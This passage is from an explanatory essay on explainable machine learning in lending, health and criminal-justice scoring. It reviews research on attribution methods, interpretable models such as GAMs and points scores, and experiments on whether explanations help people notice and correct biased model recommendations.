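| £12,000 (the woman) | 564 | 564 |
| Attribution for debt | −54 | −54 |

If she pays off £1,000, her score rises by 9 points in model 1 and falls by 12 in model 2. Model 2 is peculiar, but a model can learn such a dip from a few unusual borrowers. The attribution is correct for both models, and she cannot use it to work out which one she faces.

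The theorem generalises this example under two assumptions. First, the input can vary around the applicant's value, and the baseline includes at least one case outside that neighbourhood. If the baseline is the training data, a single distant applicant is enough. Second, the type of model is flexible enough to behave in any given way near the applicant while following a different line elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this second assumption. Attributions do answer the question for purely linear models, which do not meet it.

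Suppose an analyst uses only the attribution to decide whether a model's score rises or falls with debt. Let sensitivity be the chance of recognising a falling model and specificity the chance of recognising a rising one, each for the model on which the analyst does worst. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin does just as well, giving 0.5 for each. The same limit applies to telling whether the model responds to an input at all, which an auditor looking for a proxy wants to know.

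This is a worst-case result, and attributions might be more reliable on real models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. For a family of very simple curves, they prove that the attribution has the wrong sign more than a quarter of the time. They then trained neural networks on eight standard datasets, one of them on credit approval, and changed one input at a time by up to a tenth of its range to see how the output changed. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the tests. On tabular data, LIME and other methods that use only nearby cases did much better, but only sometimes. On images, every method was close to guessing.

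The theorem as stated does not strictly cover the boosted trees that many lenders use, because their scores change in steps rather than continuously, although a stepped version of model 2 would mislead the woman just as badly. The theorem also concerns only what people can infer from attributions, not what they can learn by running the model. An analyst who wants to know whether paying off £1,000 would help the woman can enter £11,000 and check the result. More generally, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question and then querying the model repeatedly. In their example, testing whether a model reacts to any of ten inputs takes about 20,000 runs, provided there is a known limit to how steeply its output can change. The test then never gives a false positive and detects more than 90% of the models that do react.

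### When the bank chooses the explanation

Counterfactual explanations avoid this problem because the analyst finds them by running the model on altered cases. If the bank says that the woman would have got the loan with a debt of £7,500, that is true of its model. But it is also true that she would have got it in the north, and the bank chooses which of the two to tell her.

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, build their argument on this freedom to choose an explanation. They distinguish cooperative settings, such as a developer debugging a model, from adversarial ones, in which the people giving and receiving the explanation have opposed interests. For example, an applicant refused by a bank may want to show that the refusal was discriminatory. The bank would prefer that she could not, so it has no incentive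 to pick the most revealing explanation.

The bank can choose the explanation method, its settings, the baseline, and even the model. On a standard credit dataset with 20 inputs, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each applicant. In another test, two models agreed on 94% of their predictions, yet SHAP's explanations of the same prediction could be quite different depending on which model made it. A bank could defend either model as accurate. Bordt and colleagues also argue that a complicated model has no single correct explanation, so an examiner can't object that the bank picked the wrong one.

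Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner can check the explanations only if allowed to run the model on cases of the examiner's choosing. They say an examiner with that permission should ignore the explanations and test the decisions directly, for instance by comparing approval rates between groups.

This is a good argument wherever such an examiner exists. Most applicants have none, and a selective explanation can still be useful to them if it is true, because it gives them something to work toward as long as the bank does not change its model in the meantime. Bordt and colleagues also show that banks can choose among explanations, but not how often they abuse that freedom.

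In *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of more than 300 publications, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) reach a similar conclusion through a different argument. They call an explanation system fair if people who are alike in everything relevant to the task get the same kinds of explanation, whatever group they belong to. They argue that methods that use only a model's inputs and outputs cannot certify that a decision process is fair, because for any such method there is a fair model and an unfair one that receive identical explanations. Explanations can also be made to look fairer than the model they describe.

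The survey identifies ways this can go wrong without bad intent. Attributions may divide the influence of ethnicity among proxies such as postcode, so that no single number looks alarming. Surrogates also tend to be less accurate for minorities with few members in the data. By this argument, an explanation cannot certify that a system is fair, but it can still reveal unfairness, as the woman's postcode counterfactual did.

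### A fault outside the model's logic

Even a perfect account of how a model turns inputs into scores would miss some injustices, because they come from what the developers trained the model to predict. The standard example is the health screening algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, which American health systems used to choose patients for a programme of extra care. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, patients with risk scores in the top 3% qualified automatically, and those from the 55th to the 96th percentile could join depending on their doctor's input.

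Obermeyer and colleagues had the scores, the data behind the algorithm, and records of the patients' later health. In an outcome audit, they compared Black and White patients who had the same score. If the score measured need, the two groups should have been about equally ill. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than White patients.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019) traces a racial disparity in patients' scores to what the algorithm predicted. It predicted the cost of a patient's care, which health systems treated as a measure of need. Because Black patients had less access to care, less was spent on them than on equally ill White patients, so they got lower scores. Removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

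An accurate explanation of a low score might have listed the patient's few appointments and low past spending without revealing the mistake, which was that the model predicted spending rather than illness. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a standard validity check would also have missed this, because spending is easy to measure and the model predicted it well. A sentence stating what the model predicts would have been more useful than any list of attributions.

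The remedy was also simple. Walter reported for the trade publication HealthExec that the researchers retrained the algorithm to predict a combination of health and cost, which cut the bias by 84%. PBS's *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients* describes the same change as a drop in the number of chronic conditions that the algorithm missed in Black patients, from nearly 50,000 to 8,000. These results come from past data and do not show how many more patients got care.

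The case is strong evidence that an outcome audit can find what explanations miss, but the study covered only one algorithm at one academic medical centre, as *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes. The researchers also had unusually good access to data. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare call the dataset a rare opportunity because it linked the algorithm's predictions to what went into building it and to patients' outcomes. Banks, by contrast, lack outcome records for the people they refuse loans.

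### The case for post hoc explanation

Defenders of post hoc explanation can accept most of this evidence. They reply that even an incomplete or partly inaccurate explanation can lead someone to a fault, which that person can then confirm by other means.

Developers have used explanations in this way. LIME showed that Ribeiro and colleagues' classifier relied on message headers, and counterfactuals showed that Wachter and colleagues' model of law students' grades used race. In both cases the people who read the explanation also had the model, so they could test their suspicions by changing the inputs. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* likewise treats explanations as signals to use alongside other checks. Bordt and colleagues agree that explanations are useful for debugging, where everyone wants to find the fault.

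*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) develops the philosophical side of this reply. Critics object that post hoc explanations only approximate the model. Oh answers that science has always relied on simplified models that are partly false, and that these produce knowledge if researchers state their limits and test what follows from them. Oh calls this truth within acknowledged limits "bounded factivity". Human experts also simplify when they explain their own judgements, and researchers can probe a model more systematically than they can probe a person.

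Oh's main example is a study of type 2 diabetes by Klein and colleagues, who trained a model to recognise the disease in images of pancreatic tissue. Researchers have traditionally focused on beta cells, which make insulin, but the explanations indicated that the best model relied more on other cells and on nerve structures. They also suggested that the clusters of hormone-producing cells lie closer to fat cells in people with diabetes. Klein and colleagues then tested this hypothesis by measuring the distances, and found a significant association with diabetes after allowing for age, sex and body mass index.

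Oh convincingly defends explanations in research and claims little more. The argument covers scientific models that researchers can freely examine, rests mainly on one case study, and leaves ethical obligations aside. Oh accepts the findings of Bilodeau and colleagues and takes them as a reason to design methods for specific tasks.

Lending differs in who can do the testing. A caseworker can check the woman's debt and run the model again with the corrected figure. The woman can check her records, but she cannot run the model or compare her case with other applicants' cases. How useful the explanation is to her depends on whether someone with access to the model is willing to follow it up.

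## Does a model that people can read solve the problem?

A glass-box model makes the decision itself and is simple enough to read, so nobody needs a separate method to explain it. If the woman's bank used one and published it, she could work out for herself why she scored 540 and what would have raised her to 580. The computer scientist Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that high-stakes decisions should use such models instead of explained black boxes. The argument has four premises:

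1. When the data consist of meaningful columns such as age or income, a readable model is usually about as accurate as a black box.
2. An explanation cannot match a black box everywhere. If it did, people could use the explanation and throw the black box away.
3. Even an explanation that matches the black box's outputs may leave out too much to make sense of them.
4. A black box makes it harder for people to take account of facts outside the data, and a complicated one invites mistakes in data entry.

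If all this is right, using a black box makes decisions harder to understand without making them more accurate. Rudin therefore suggests banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker rule would only require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate readable models are at the same task.

The premise about imperfect explanations is convincing for surrogates but doesn't apply to counterfactuals, which are true statements about the black box. Rudin objects to counterfactuals on other grounds, including that the "minimal" change may differ from person to person. One applicant might find it easier to pay off £4,500 of debt, and another to earn more.

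Rudin illustrates the last premise with COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts reoffending. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to account for it themselves, and many may not know they need to. It also needs more than 130 inputs. If staff mistype 1% of them at random, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). But the risk of typing errors is a reason to prefer models with few inputs, whether or not people can read those models.

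### Points scores

The simplest glass-box models assign points for certain facts about a person and add them up. American courts use one called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. It produces one score for the risk of missing a hearing, another for the risk of a new arrest, and a flag for the risk of a new violent arrest.

The nine factors are the defendant's age, whether the current charge is violent, any other pending charge, earlier misdemeanour, felony and violent convictions, hearings missed in the past two years, hearings missed before that, and any earlier sentence to incarceration. Seven of them count towards the new-arrest score. The points below come from Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), and the defendant is invented.

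| Factor | Points | This defendant |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | 2 | 2 |
| Pending charge at the time of arrest | 3 | 3 |
| Earlier misdemeanour conviction | 1 | 1 |
| Earlier felony conviction | 1 | 0 |
| Earlier violent convictions | 1 for one or two, 2 for more | 0 |
| Hearings missed in the past two years | 1 for one, 2 for more | 1 |
| Earlier sentence to incarceration | 2 | 0 |
| Total | at most 13 | 7 |

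A table converts the total into a score from 1 to 6, and 7 points give a 5. If the defendant's lawyer shows that the pending charge had already been dropped, the total falls to 4 points and the score to 3. The lawyer can calculate the new score by hand, without access to any software.

According to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Research Summary* (2021), researchers developed the PSA on about 750,000 cases from roughly 300 jurisdictions and validated it on another 500,000. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores in courts, reports that the PSA's weights appear to be rounded odds ratios from a logistic regression. An odds ratio of 3 means a factor triples the odds of the outcome. Odds ratios combine by multiplication, but the PSA adds its points, so the score would simplify even that regression.

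*PSA Requirements* (2022), by Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, requires courts that use the PSA to list the defendant's result on all nine factors in each report. It also forbids staff to calculate the scores by hand, because people make arithmetic errors. The formula determines only part of the decision, since each local system writes its own table matching scores to release conditions, and the judge may depart from it. Researchers have run a trial in a court to test how the PSA affects judges' decisions.

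### Additive models

Points scores are crude, since a defendant's risk does not suddenly drop on his 23rd birthday. A generalised additive model (GAM) replaces the points with curves:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

Here E[y] is the expected outcome, such as the probability of death, and β₀ is a constant. Each curve fⱼ gives the contribution of one input, xⱼ. The function g converts the expected outcome to a scale on which the contributions add up, usually the logarithm of the odds when the outcome is yes or no.

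In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues built a model of this kind to predict deaths among pneumonia patients. Its curve for age is about −0.25 for patients under 50 and rises to about 0.35 for those 85 and older. If g is the log of the odds, the difference of 0.60 means that an 85-year-old's odds of dying are about 1.8 times (e^0.60) those of a patient under 50 whose record is otherwise the same. A reader can also look for curves whose shapes make no sense. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) warns about jumps at round numbers, which almost always come from human or policy effects.

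A plain GAM cannot represent an input whose effect depends on another input. Adding terms fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) for selected pairs solves this, and a reader can view each term as a heat map. The eight invented scores from the woman's bank fit such a formula exactly. The formula starts from the typical applicant's 630 and subtracts 24 points for her income, 18 for her debt and 12 for her postcode. It then subtracts another 36 because she has both the larger debt and the southern postcode. SHAP split those 36 points equally between debt and postcode, which hid that the bank penalises debt more heavily in the south.

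The explainable boosting machine (EBM), from Microsoft Research, is a GAM that gets its curves from boosted trees. Each tree uses one input or one chosen pair, so all the trees that use only age, for example, add up to a single curve. The trees in an ordinary boosted model can each mix several inputs, and the result can't be drawn. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) notes that the EBM's structure gives an exact explanation of every prediction.

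An exact explanation can still be hard to read. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the pair terms in EBMs and similar models often have such irregular contours that practitioners cannot check them against what they know. Koike's alternative restricts every pair term to a simple hill-like shape. On six datasets, it was about as accurate as standard GAMs and nearly as accurate as GAMs with pair terms.

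### The pneumonia case

The best-known argument for readable models comes from a project in the mid-1990s. Researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models they trained. The team also tried a method that produces readable rules, including one that said patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

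Pneumonia patients with a history of asthma really did die at a lower rate than other pneumonia patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked well. A model trained on those records would therefore rate them as low-risk and recommend treating them at home, without the intensive care that had lowered their death rate.

The team assumed that the neural networks contained the same pattern. They could have corrected it, for example by removing asthma from the data, but they could not tell what other such patterns the networks contained. They therefore chose logistic regression, a less accurate model whose weights they could inspect and change.

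Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a GAM with pair terms on 9,847 of the project's patients and tested it on another 4,352. It too gave asthma a negative risk score. It also rated patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain as lower-risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care. The abstract of the AAAS talk *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* adds that the 1990s team had missed the chest pain problem because its rule-based system produced no rule about chest pain. A readable model can thus still leave a fault in the data undiscovered.

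An analyst using SHAP might have found the asthma effect in a neural network, but would have had no guarantee of seeing every effect. The GAM has 56 terms, and a doctor can look through them all without already suspecting a problem, but still has to supply the medical knowledge. According to Caruana, the same model is right for a health insurer, which wants to predict deaths under existing care, but needs to be corrected before anyone uses it to choose treatment.

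People can easily repair the model by setting the asthma term to zero or redrawing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. They have to judge how far to raise it, because the records contain little evidence of how these patients fare without intensive care.

### Does readability cost accuracy?

Caruana and colleagues compared models by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The GAM with pairs scored 0.858, against 0.849 for boosted trees and 0.843 for logistic regression, so using a readable model did not reduce AUC on this dataset.

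Larger comparisons suggest that this is common but not universal. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, tested seven kinds of GAM and seven common machine learning models on twenty datasets and found no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, compared 16 models on 51 datasets chosen to represent real prediction tasks. The EBM clearly beat linear models but ranked below the best black boxes. The ratings imply that LightGBM, a popular boosted-tree method, would beat it on about four datasets in five.

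The size of the gap matters more than the ranking, and it varies greatly between datasets. These are some of Erickson and colleagues' results, with the best result of any model in the last column:

| Task | Linear model | EBM | LightGBM | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home-equity credit (AUC) | 0.786 | 0.799 | 0.799 | 0.801 |
| Credit card default (AUC) | 0.745 | 0.784 | 0.785 | 0.788 |
| Drivers' use of coupons (AUC) | 0.735 | 0.807 | 0.845 | 0.852 |
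| Protein structure (error, lower is better) | 5.142 | 4.226 | 3.384 | 2.912 |

On the two credit datasets, the best black box correctly ranks only two to four more pairs per thousand than the EBM. A bank could hardly justify using an unreadable model for that difference alone. On the protein data, however, the EBM's typical error is 45% larger than the best model's.

*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) reports an intermediate case, where a black box had an AUC of 0.917 and a GAM had 0.900. It concludes that an accurate black box with good explanations can be a reasonable choice, a position Rudin rejects.

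No single readable method always predicts best. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 of them on 216 datasets in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*. Explainable boosting machines (EBMs) were among the best at predicting quantities, but there was no stable ranking for yes-or-no outcomes, such as default and rearrest. A bank that gets a poor result from one readable model has therefore not shown that it needs a black box.

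The case for glass-box models is much stronger for a credit file than for a scan or a job applicant's covering letter. A single pixel, unlike a column such as income, means nothing by itself, so a curve for each pixel would be useless. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that machine learning brings its largest gains on audio, video and text, whereas criminal risk scores use a few recorded facts, and the evidence that newer methods improve on older ones there is mixed. Rudin accepts that deep learning has major advantages in computer vision, but argues that developers can build some interpretability into those models without losing accuracy.

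### Why many models can be almost equally good

Rudin has a theoretical reason to expect readable models to do well. For a given dataset, consider every model f whose error is within a small margin ε of the best:

{ f : error(f) ≤ lowest possible error + ε }

Researchers call the set of models that predict about equally well the Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The set is often large. Many inputs overlap, so a model can use rent in place of income and predict almost as well. Much of what decides the outcome, such as a future illness, is not in the data, so making a model more complex adds little accuracy. Limited test data also make small differences between models hard to detect. If a model errs on 15% of 1,000 test loans, chance makes that figure uncertain by about two percentage points either way, so a model that errs on 16% may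 be no worse.

A larger set is more likely to include a model that people can read. Rudin's example is a three-rule model that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. Its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida.

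A computer found these rules by minimising

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.01, for instance, the method adds a rule only if it corrects at least 1% of the cases. The search is computationally hard, which is one reason developers often prefer black boxes.

*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey, calls it almost "magical" that simple, accurate models exist for so many real datasets. A large Rashomon set makes such a model likely but does not guarantee one. It also makes some individual decisions arbitrary. The two models that Bordt and colleagues compared disagreed on 6% of predictions, so the results for those applicants would depend on which model the bank picked. The bank could choose the model with the smaller gap between groups.

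### Do readers notice the mistakes?

A readable model prevents an unjust decision only if somebody spots the fault and acts on it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, using four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some saw its formula and others only its predictions, and the model used either two facts about each apartment or eight. The predictions were practically the same in every version, so any difference in behaviour had to come from the presentation.

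The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group with no model. Participants who saw the two-input formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. But on ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than participants with the eight-input black box did, although the model was more accurate than the participants.

The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so its price was far too high. Participants who could see the formula stayed closer to this bad prediction than those who could not. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result. Findings for a less unusual apartment, with two bathrooms, were mixed.

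This is probably because the formula distracted people from the apartment itself. In the third experiment, 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model, and the disadvantage disappeared. In the fourth, with 800 people, it returned, except among people who were warned that the combination of rooms was unusual.

The participants were lay people pricing apartments with a linear model, and a trained caseworker might do better. The experiments also contain evidence in favour of readable models. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues knew which apartments the model would misprice because they could read the weight on bathrooms in its formula. As in the pneumonia case, readability helped experts who examined the whole model in advance, but it did not help people who judged a single case with the formula beside it.

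### Readable models with proxies

The Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016) states that the PSA, which the foundation developed, does not use race, ethnicity or geography. Anyone can confirm this from the list of factors. But the PSA adds two points for being 22 or younger, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that Black defendants in American data tend to be younger than White defendants. If 40% of one group and 20% of another are under 23, this factor adds an average of 0.8 points to the first group's totals and 0.4 to the second's. Readers need data on defendants, as well as the formula, to see whom the age factor affects.

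The outcome a model predicts can also be a proxy. The PSA predicts new arrests, which depend on where the police patrol and on who commits crimes. Amsterdam also chose a readable model to screen welfare applications and still found bias when it piloted the model.

Readability does make such choices easier to argue about, because everyone can see the rule. Rudin's three rules treat young men worse than young women with the same record. Some people will call that discrimination, while Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite evidence that ignoring gender can lead a score to overstate the risk that women pose.

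### Simple models kept secret

COMPAS shows that a model can be both simple and opaque. Rudin thinks, based on its documentation, that people could read the model if its owner, Equivant, published it, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that attempts to reconstruct it suggest a roughly linear formula. But Equivant treats it as a trade secret. *Pretrial Assessments*, from the American association of pretrial services agencies (NAPSA), quotes researchers who say the company refuses to share the factors, weights, scaling and detailed validations.

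Secrecy has also made it harder to criticise COMPAS accurately. The news organisation ProPublica fitted its own linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that ProPublica's model was only a surrogate for COMPAS. Race might have predicted the scores because it correlates with age and criminal history, and COMPAS may not depend on race in any other way. Outsiders can read the PSA's formula to check whether it uses race, but they cannot do this with COMPAS.

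The obstacle is commercial, because a company can hardly charge for three short rules. Rudin proposes paying developers a lump sum for a readable model and then publishing it. The proposed ban on unnecessary black boxes would also put pressure on vendors, but someone has to show that a readable model is equally accurate. That was possible in Broward County because the data are public. Elsewhere, a court or regulator might have to make the vendor or its customers release the data.

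## Do explanations help people correct unfair recommendations?

In many organisations, a model recommends a decision and a person makes the final choice. Suppose the woman's bank works this way, and a loan officer sees the model's recommendation to refuse her along with a chart in which her postcode counts against her. The officer may notice that this is unfair to people in the south, and may also override the recommendation. Neither guarantees fairer decisions, since an officer can recognise a bias and still follow the recommendation, or can override recommendations that were right.

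Experiments can measure separately what people notice and what they decide. Researchers show people biased recommendations, explain the recommendations to only some of them, and compare the groups.

### A loan model biased against women

For *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024) recruited 369 people in the United States through an online platform and analysed the answers of 350. The participants judged whether borrowers on the lending website Prosper would repay on time. The loan records were real, but the researchers invented each borrower's gender and university. To imitate records shaped by past discrimination, they assigned genders so that 40% of the women and 60% of the men had repaid on time.

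They then trained simple models on these data. Some models used gender directly, while others instead used university, a proxy feature because some of the universities were women's colleges. Each participant worked with one model and judged two sets of ten applicants. In each set, the model predicted on-time repayment for two of the five women and three of the five men, so its demographic parity ratio was (2/5)/(3/5), or 0.67. Some participants saw only the predictions, while others also saw a bar chart of how much each input had raised or lowered the prediction.

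Between the two sets, the researchers warned every participant that the model had approved women at about 65% of the rate for men, when the ratio should be at least 80%. They also told some participants with the university model which universities had mostly female students.

The table gives the average changes. The fairness rating is how strongly participants agreed, on a five-point scale, that the model was fair across genders. Asterisks mark changes that remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

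| Comparison | Model's input | Fairness rating | Women approved | Parity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chart, against no chart | Gender | −0.89* | −13 points* | −0.13* |
| Chart, against no chart | University | +0.11 | −7 points* | −0.10* |
| After the warning, with a chart | Gender | −0.01 | +8 points* | +0.09 |
| After the warning, with a chart | University | −0.43* | +7 points* | +0.10* |
| After the warning and the college information, with a chart | University | −0.66* | +10 points* | +0.16* |
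| Chart and warning, against neither | Gender | −1.01* | not given | +0.01 |
| Chart, warning and college information, against neither | University | −0.46* | not given | +0.03 |

The chart made direct bias much easier to notice. Participants who saw gender among the bars rated the model as less fair, and the share who cited unfairness as a reason for disagreeing with it rose by 33 percentage points. When the bias was indirect, through women's colleges, the chart had no significant effect on either measure.

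But participants who saw a chart approved fewer women in both cases, while their approval of men did not change significantly. People who could see that the model penalised women followed it more closely than people who could not. Participants in every version of the experiment, including these, were still less biased than the model alone.

This gap between noticing bias and acting on it may be exaggerated, because the researchers counted neutral answers as agreement with the model. Some participants who recognised the bias answered neutrally. If the model had recommended refusing a woman, a participant who gave a neutral answer would be counted as refusing her too.

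The chart also made participants slightly more accurate, by an estimated 4 points with the gender model. They wrongly refused more of the good payers but approved fewer of the people who would pay late. Accuracy rose because women in the invented data were less likely to repay on time. A lender who accepted those records without asking what lay behind them could say that the chart had helped. The lower parity ratio is unjust only for some further reason, such as that past discrimination produced the difference in repayment or that gender is not a proper basis for refusing credit. American law already forbids lenders to base credit decisions on gender.

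### What a warning adds

Among participants who had charts and the university model, the warning raised the parity ratio by 0.10, or by 0.16 if they also learned which universities were women's colleges. Without charts, the increases were 0.04 and 0.06, and neither was significant. Goyal and colleagues suggest that people without a chart knew about the bias but could not tell which predictions it had affected. One participant suspected that Bryn Mawr was a women's college but did not know how to find discrimination in the information shown.

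The warning seems mainly to have undone the harm from the chart, which weakens the case for combining explanations with warnings. The chart alone had lowered the parity ratio, and participants who had both a chart and a warning ended up with a ratio only 0.03 higher than those who had neither, a difference well within the range of chance.

Even the advantage of warning people who have charts is uncertain. Going by the reported standard errors, the difference between rises of 0.16 and 0.06 could easily be due to chance. No group judged the second set of applicants without a warning. Everyone had also just answered a survey question about whether the model was fair across genders, which may have made some of them more wary.

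An organisation that knows enough to write such a warning could often repair the model instead. Goyal and colleagues accept this, but point out that some organisations can run a model without being able to change it. A warning is easy for them to add, and the experiment gives some reason to do so if staff already see charts, but no good reason to introduce the charts.

### Explanations that people take as justifications

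Goyal and colleagues propose that a chart exposing a bias can lead people to follow that bias because explanations help them rationalise the model's predictions. A bare prediction that a woman will pay late prompts the participant to look for reasons, while a chart supplies reasons that may seem sensible enough to accept.

The best evidence for this comes from the reasons participants wrote down. People without charts judged the universities by their own impressions, and one had never heard of Kenyon College. People with charts tended to adopt the model's view. They wrote that applicants from mixed colleges had gone to a good college and that applicants from women's colleges had not. The researchers had chosen colleges with similar rankings, so the participants probably got this opinion from the chart.

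Some participants kept deferring to the model after the warning. One wrote that if the AI was discriminating, "it probably has a good reason to". Another agreed that a woman would pay late because her chart had more negative bars than positive ones, although the positive bars would have outweighed the negative ones without the bar for gender. Others wrote that they had tried to ignore gender, and some overrode the model for that reason. The researchers found the comments about gender and universities by searching for keywords, took the examples of deference from a random sample, and did not report how common each kind of comment was. The comments show that some people rationalised, but not that rationalisation explains the whole fall in approvals.

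A second experiment found a similar effect with race. In *The Effects of AI Biases and Explanations on Human Decision Fairness*, Wang, Liang and Yin asked people to act as travel agents bidding for one-night stays in New York. Each listing came from Airbnb and showed the host's race. Lower bids earned participants more, but a bid below the host's hidden asking price earned nothing. Most participants saw a model's prediction of that price, and half of these also saw SHAP values as coloured highlights on the listing. The model was either strongly biased against Black hosts or nearly unbiased. The researchers analysed data from 459 participants.

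The researchers expressed each bid as a share of the client's budget, which was $200 or $250, and subtracted the average for White hosts from the average for Black hosts. A negative result means lower bids to Black hosts. Across all ten listings, the median was −0.011 without explanations and −0.023 with them. For a pair of nearly identical listings whose hosts differed in race, the median was 0 without explanations and −0.036 with them, which is about $7 on a budget of $200. Both differences were statistically significant.

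The model's bias mattered far more than the explanations. Across all ten listings, the median was −0.082 for participants with the strongly biased model and −0.004 for those with the other model. If a bank had to choose between explaining a biased model and reducing its bias, this experiment clearly supports reducing the bias.

Wang and colleagues also think that explanations may have made the bias look like a genuine pattern in the data. In a sense it was one, since Black hosts in the dataset charged less even for similar listings. But they report no reasons from participants, so their data support the effect but not this account of why it occurred. The figures for explanations also combine results from both models, including the nearly unbiased one, which gave race very little weight. When participants later bid on ten more listings without the model, the groups no longer differed significantly.

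### Overrides triggered by a suspicious word

Explanations sometimes lead people to resist a biased model. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) gave 600 lay people 14 short biographies and asked whether each described a professor or a teacher. Each biography came with a model's recommendation. Six of the recommendations were wrong, all in line with gender stereotypes. The model classified three women professors as teachers and three men teachers as professors.

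One group saw only the recommendations. A second group also saw highlighted words relevant to the task, such as "research". A third saw highlighted words associated with gender, such as "husband". The highlights came from LIME and accurately described two different models. The researchers chose biographies for which both models gave the same recommendations, so any difference in behaviour came from the explanations.

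Seeing the gendered words made participants rate the model as less fair (2.54 on average on a five-point scale, against 3.53 for those who saw the task-relevant words) and override its recommendations more often. Those who thought the model least fair overrode 52% of its recommendations, compared with 31% for those who thought it fairest.

Their decisions also became more equal between men and women. Without explanations, participants mistook about 41% of the women professors for teachers but only 22% of the men, a gap of 19.3 points. The gap was 9.7 points when explanations featured gendered words, but wider than with no explanation when they featured task-relevant words.

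Yet the explanations did not make participants better at recognising the model's mistakes. About 59% of their answers were right without explanations, 57% with task-relevant words and 58% with gendered words, and the differences were not significant. People who saw gendered words overrode more wrong recommendations and more right ones, in roughly the same proportion as before. The gender gap narrowed because they mistook fewer women professors, but more men professors, for teachers.

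The same thing could happen at a bank. Suppose a model refuses loans to ten women, four of whom would have repaid. An officer who suspects bias and overturns five of the refusals at random will, on average, approve two women who repay and three who default, leaving two who would have repaid without a loan. The approval rate for women rises and the parity ratio improves, but the officer has not learned which refusals were mistaken.

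Whether this is progress depends on the kind of injustice. If the goal is equal approval rates, overriding recommendations that seem suspicious can help. But a woman whom the bank wrongly refuses needs someone to recognise the error in her own case, and explanations that highlighted gender-related information did not help participants do that.

Explanations that showed task-relevant words made equally biased recommendations look fairer, and people overrode them less. Schoeffer and colleagues also warn that a bank could therefore influence how often its staff object by choosing which explanation they see, without changing any recommendation.

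Visible bias led people to resist the model in this experiment but to follow it in the loan experiment. The difference may be due to the format of the explanations. In the biographies, gendered words were the whole explanation, whereas the loan chart mixed gender with respectable reasons such as employment and loan size. This is only a guess, because no experiment has compared the two formats directly on the same task.

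### Do people read the explanations?

Another possibility is that many people hardly look at the explanations. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) found this in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, although they had planned to compare ways of presenting explanations. Participants predicted which university students would drop out. They made a first choice, saw the model's suggestion, usually with an explanation, and then made a final choice.

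To catch careless participants, the researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer inside one explanation. Of those who received this test and had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed the instruction. In 44.8% of cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation.

The researchers later judged that they had hidden the instruction too well. In every one of those cases, the model also agreed with the participant's first choice, so participants had little reason to read on. They generally took about half as long over the final choice when the model agreed with them. Their accuracy rose from 65.5% on the first choice to 72.3% on the final one, so they were not simply clicking through.

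Reading explanations mainly when one disagrees with the model is a poor way to catch bias. A loan officer who shares the model's bias will often agree with its recommendations, and so will have the least reason to read the explanation that might reveal the problem.

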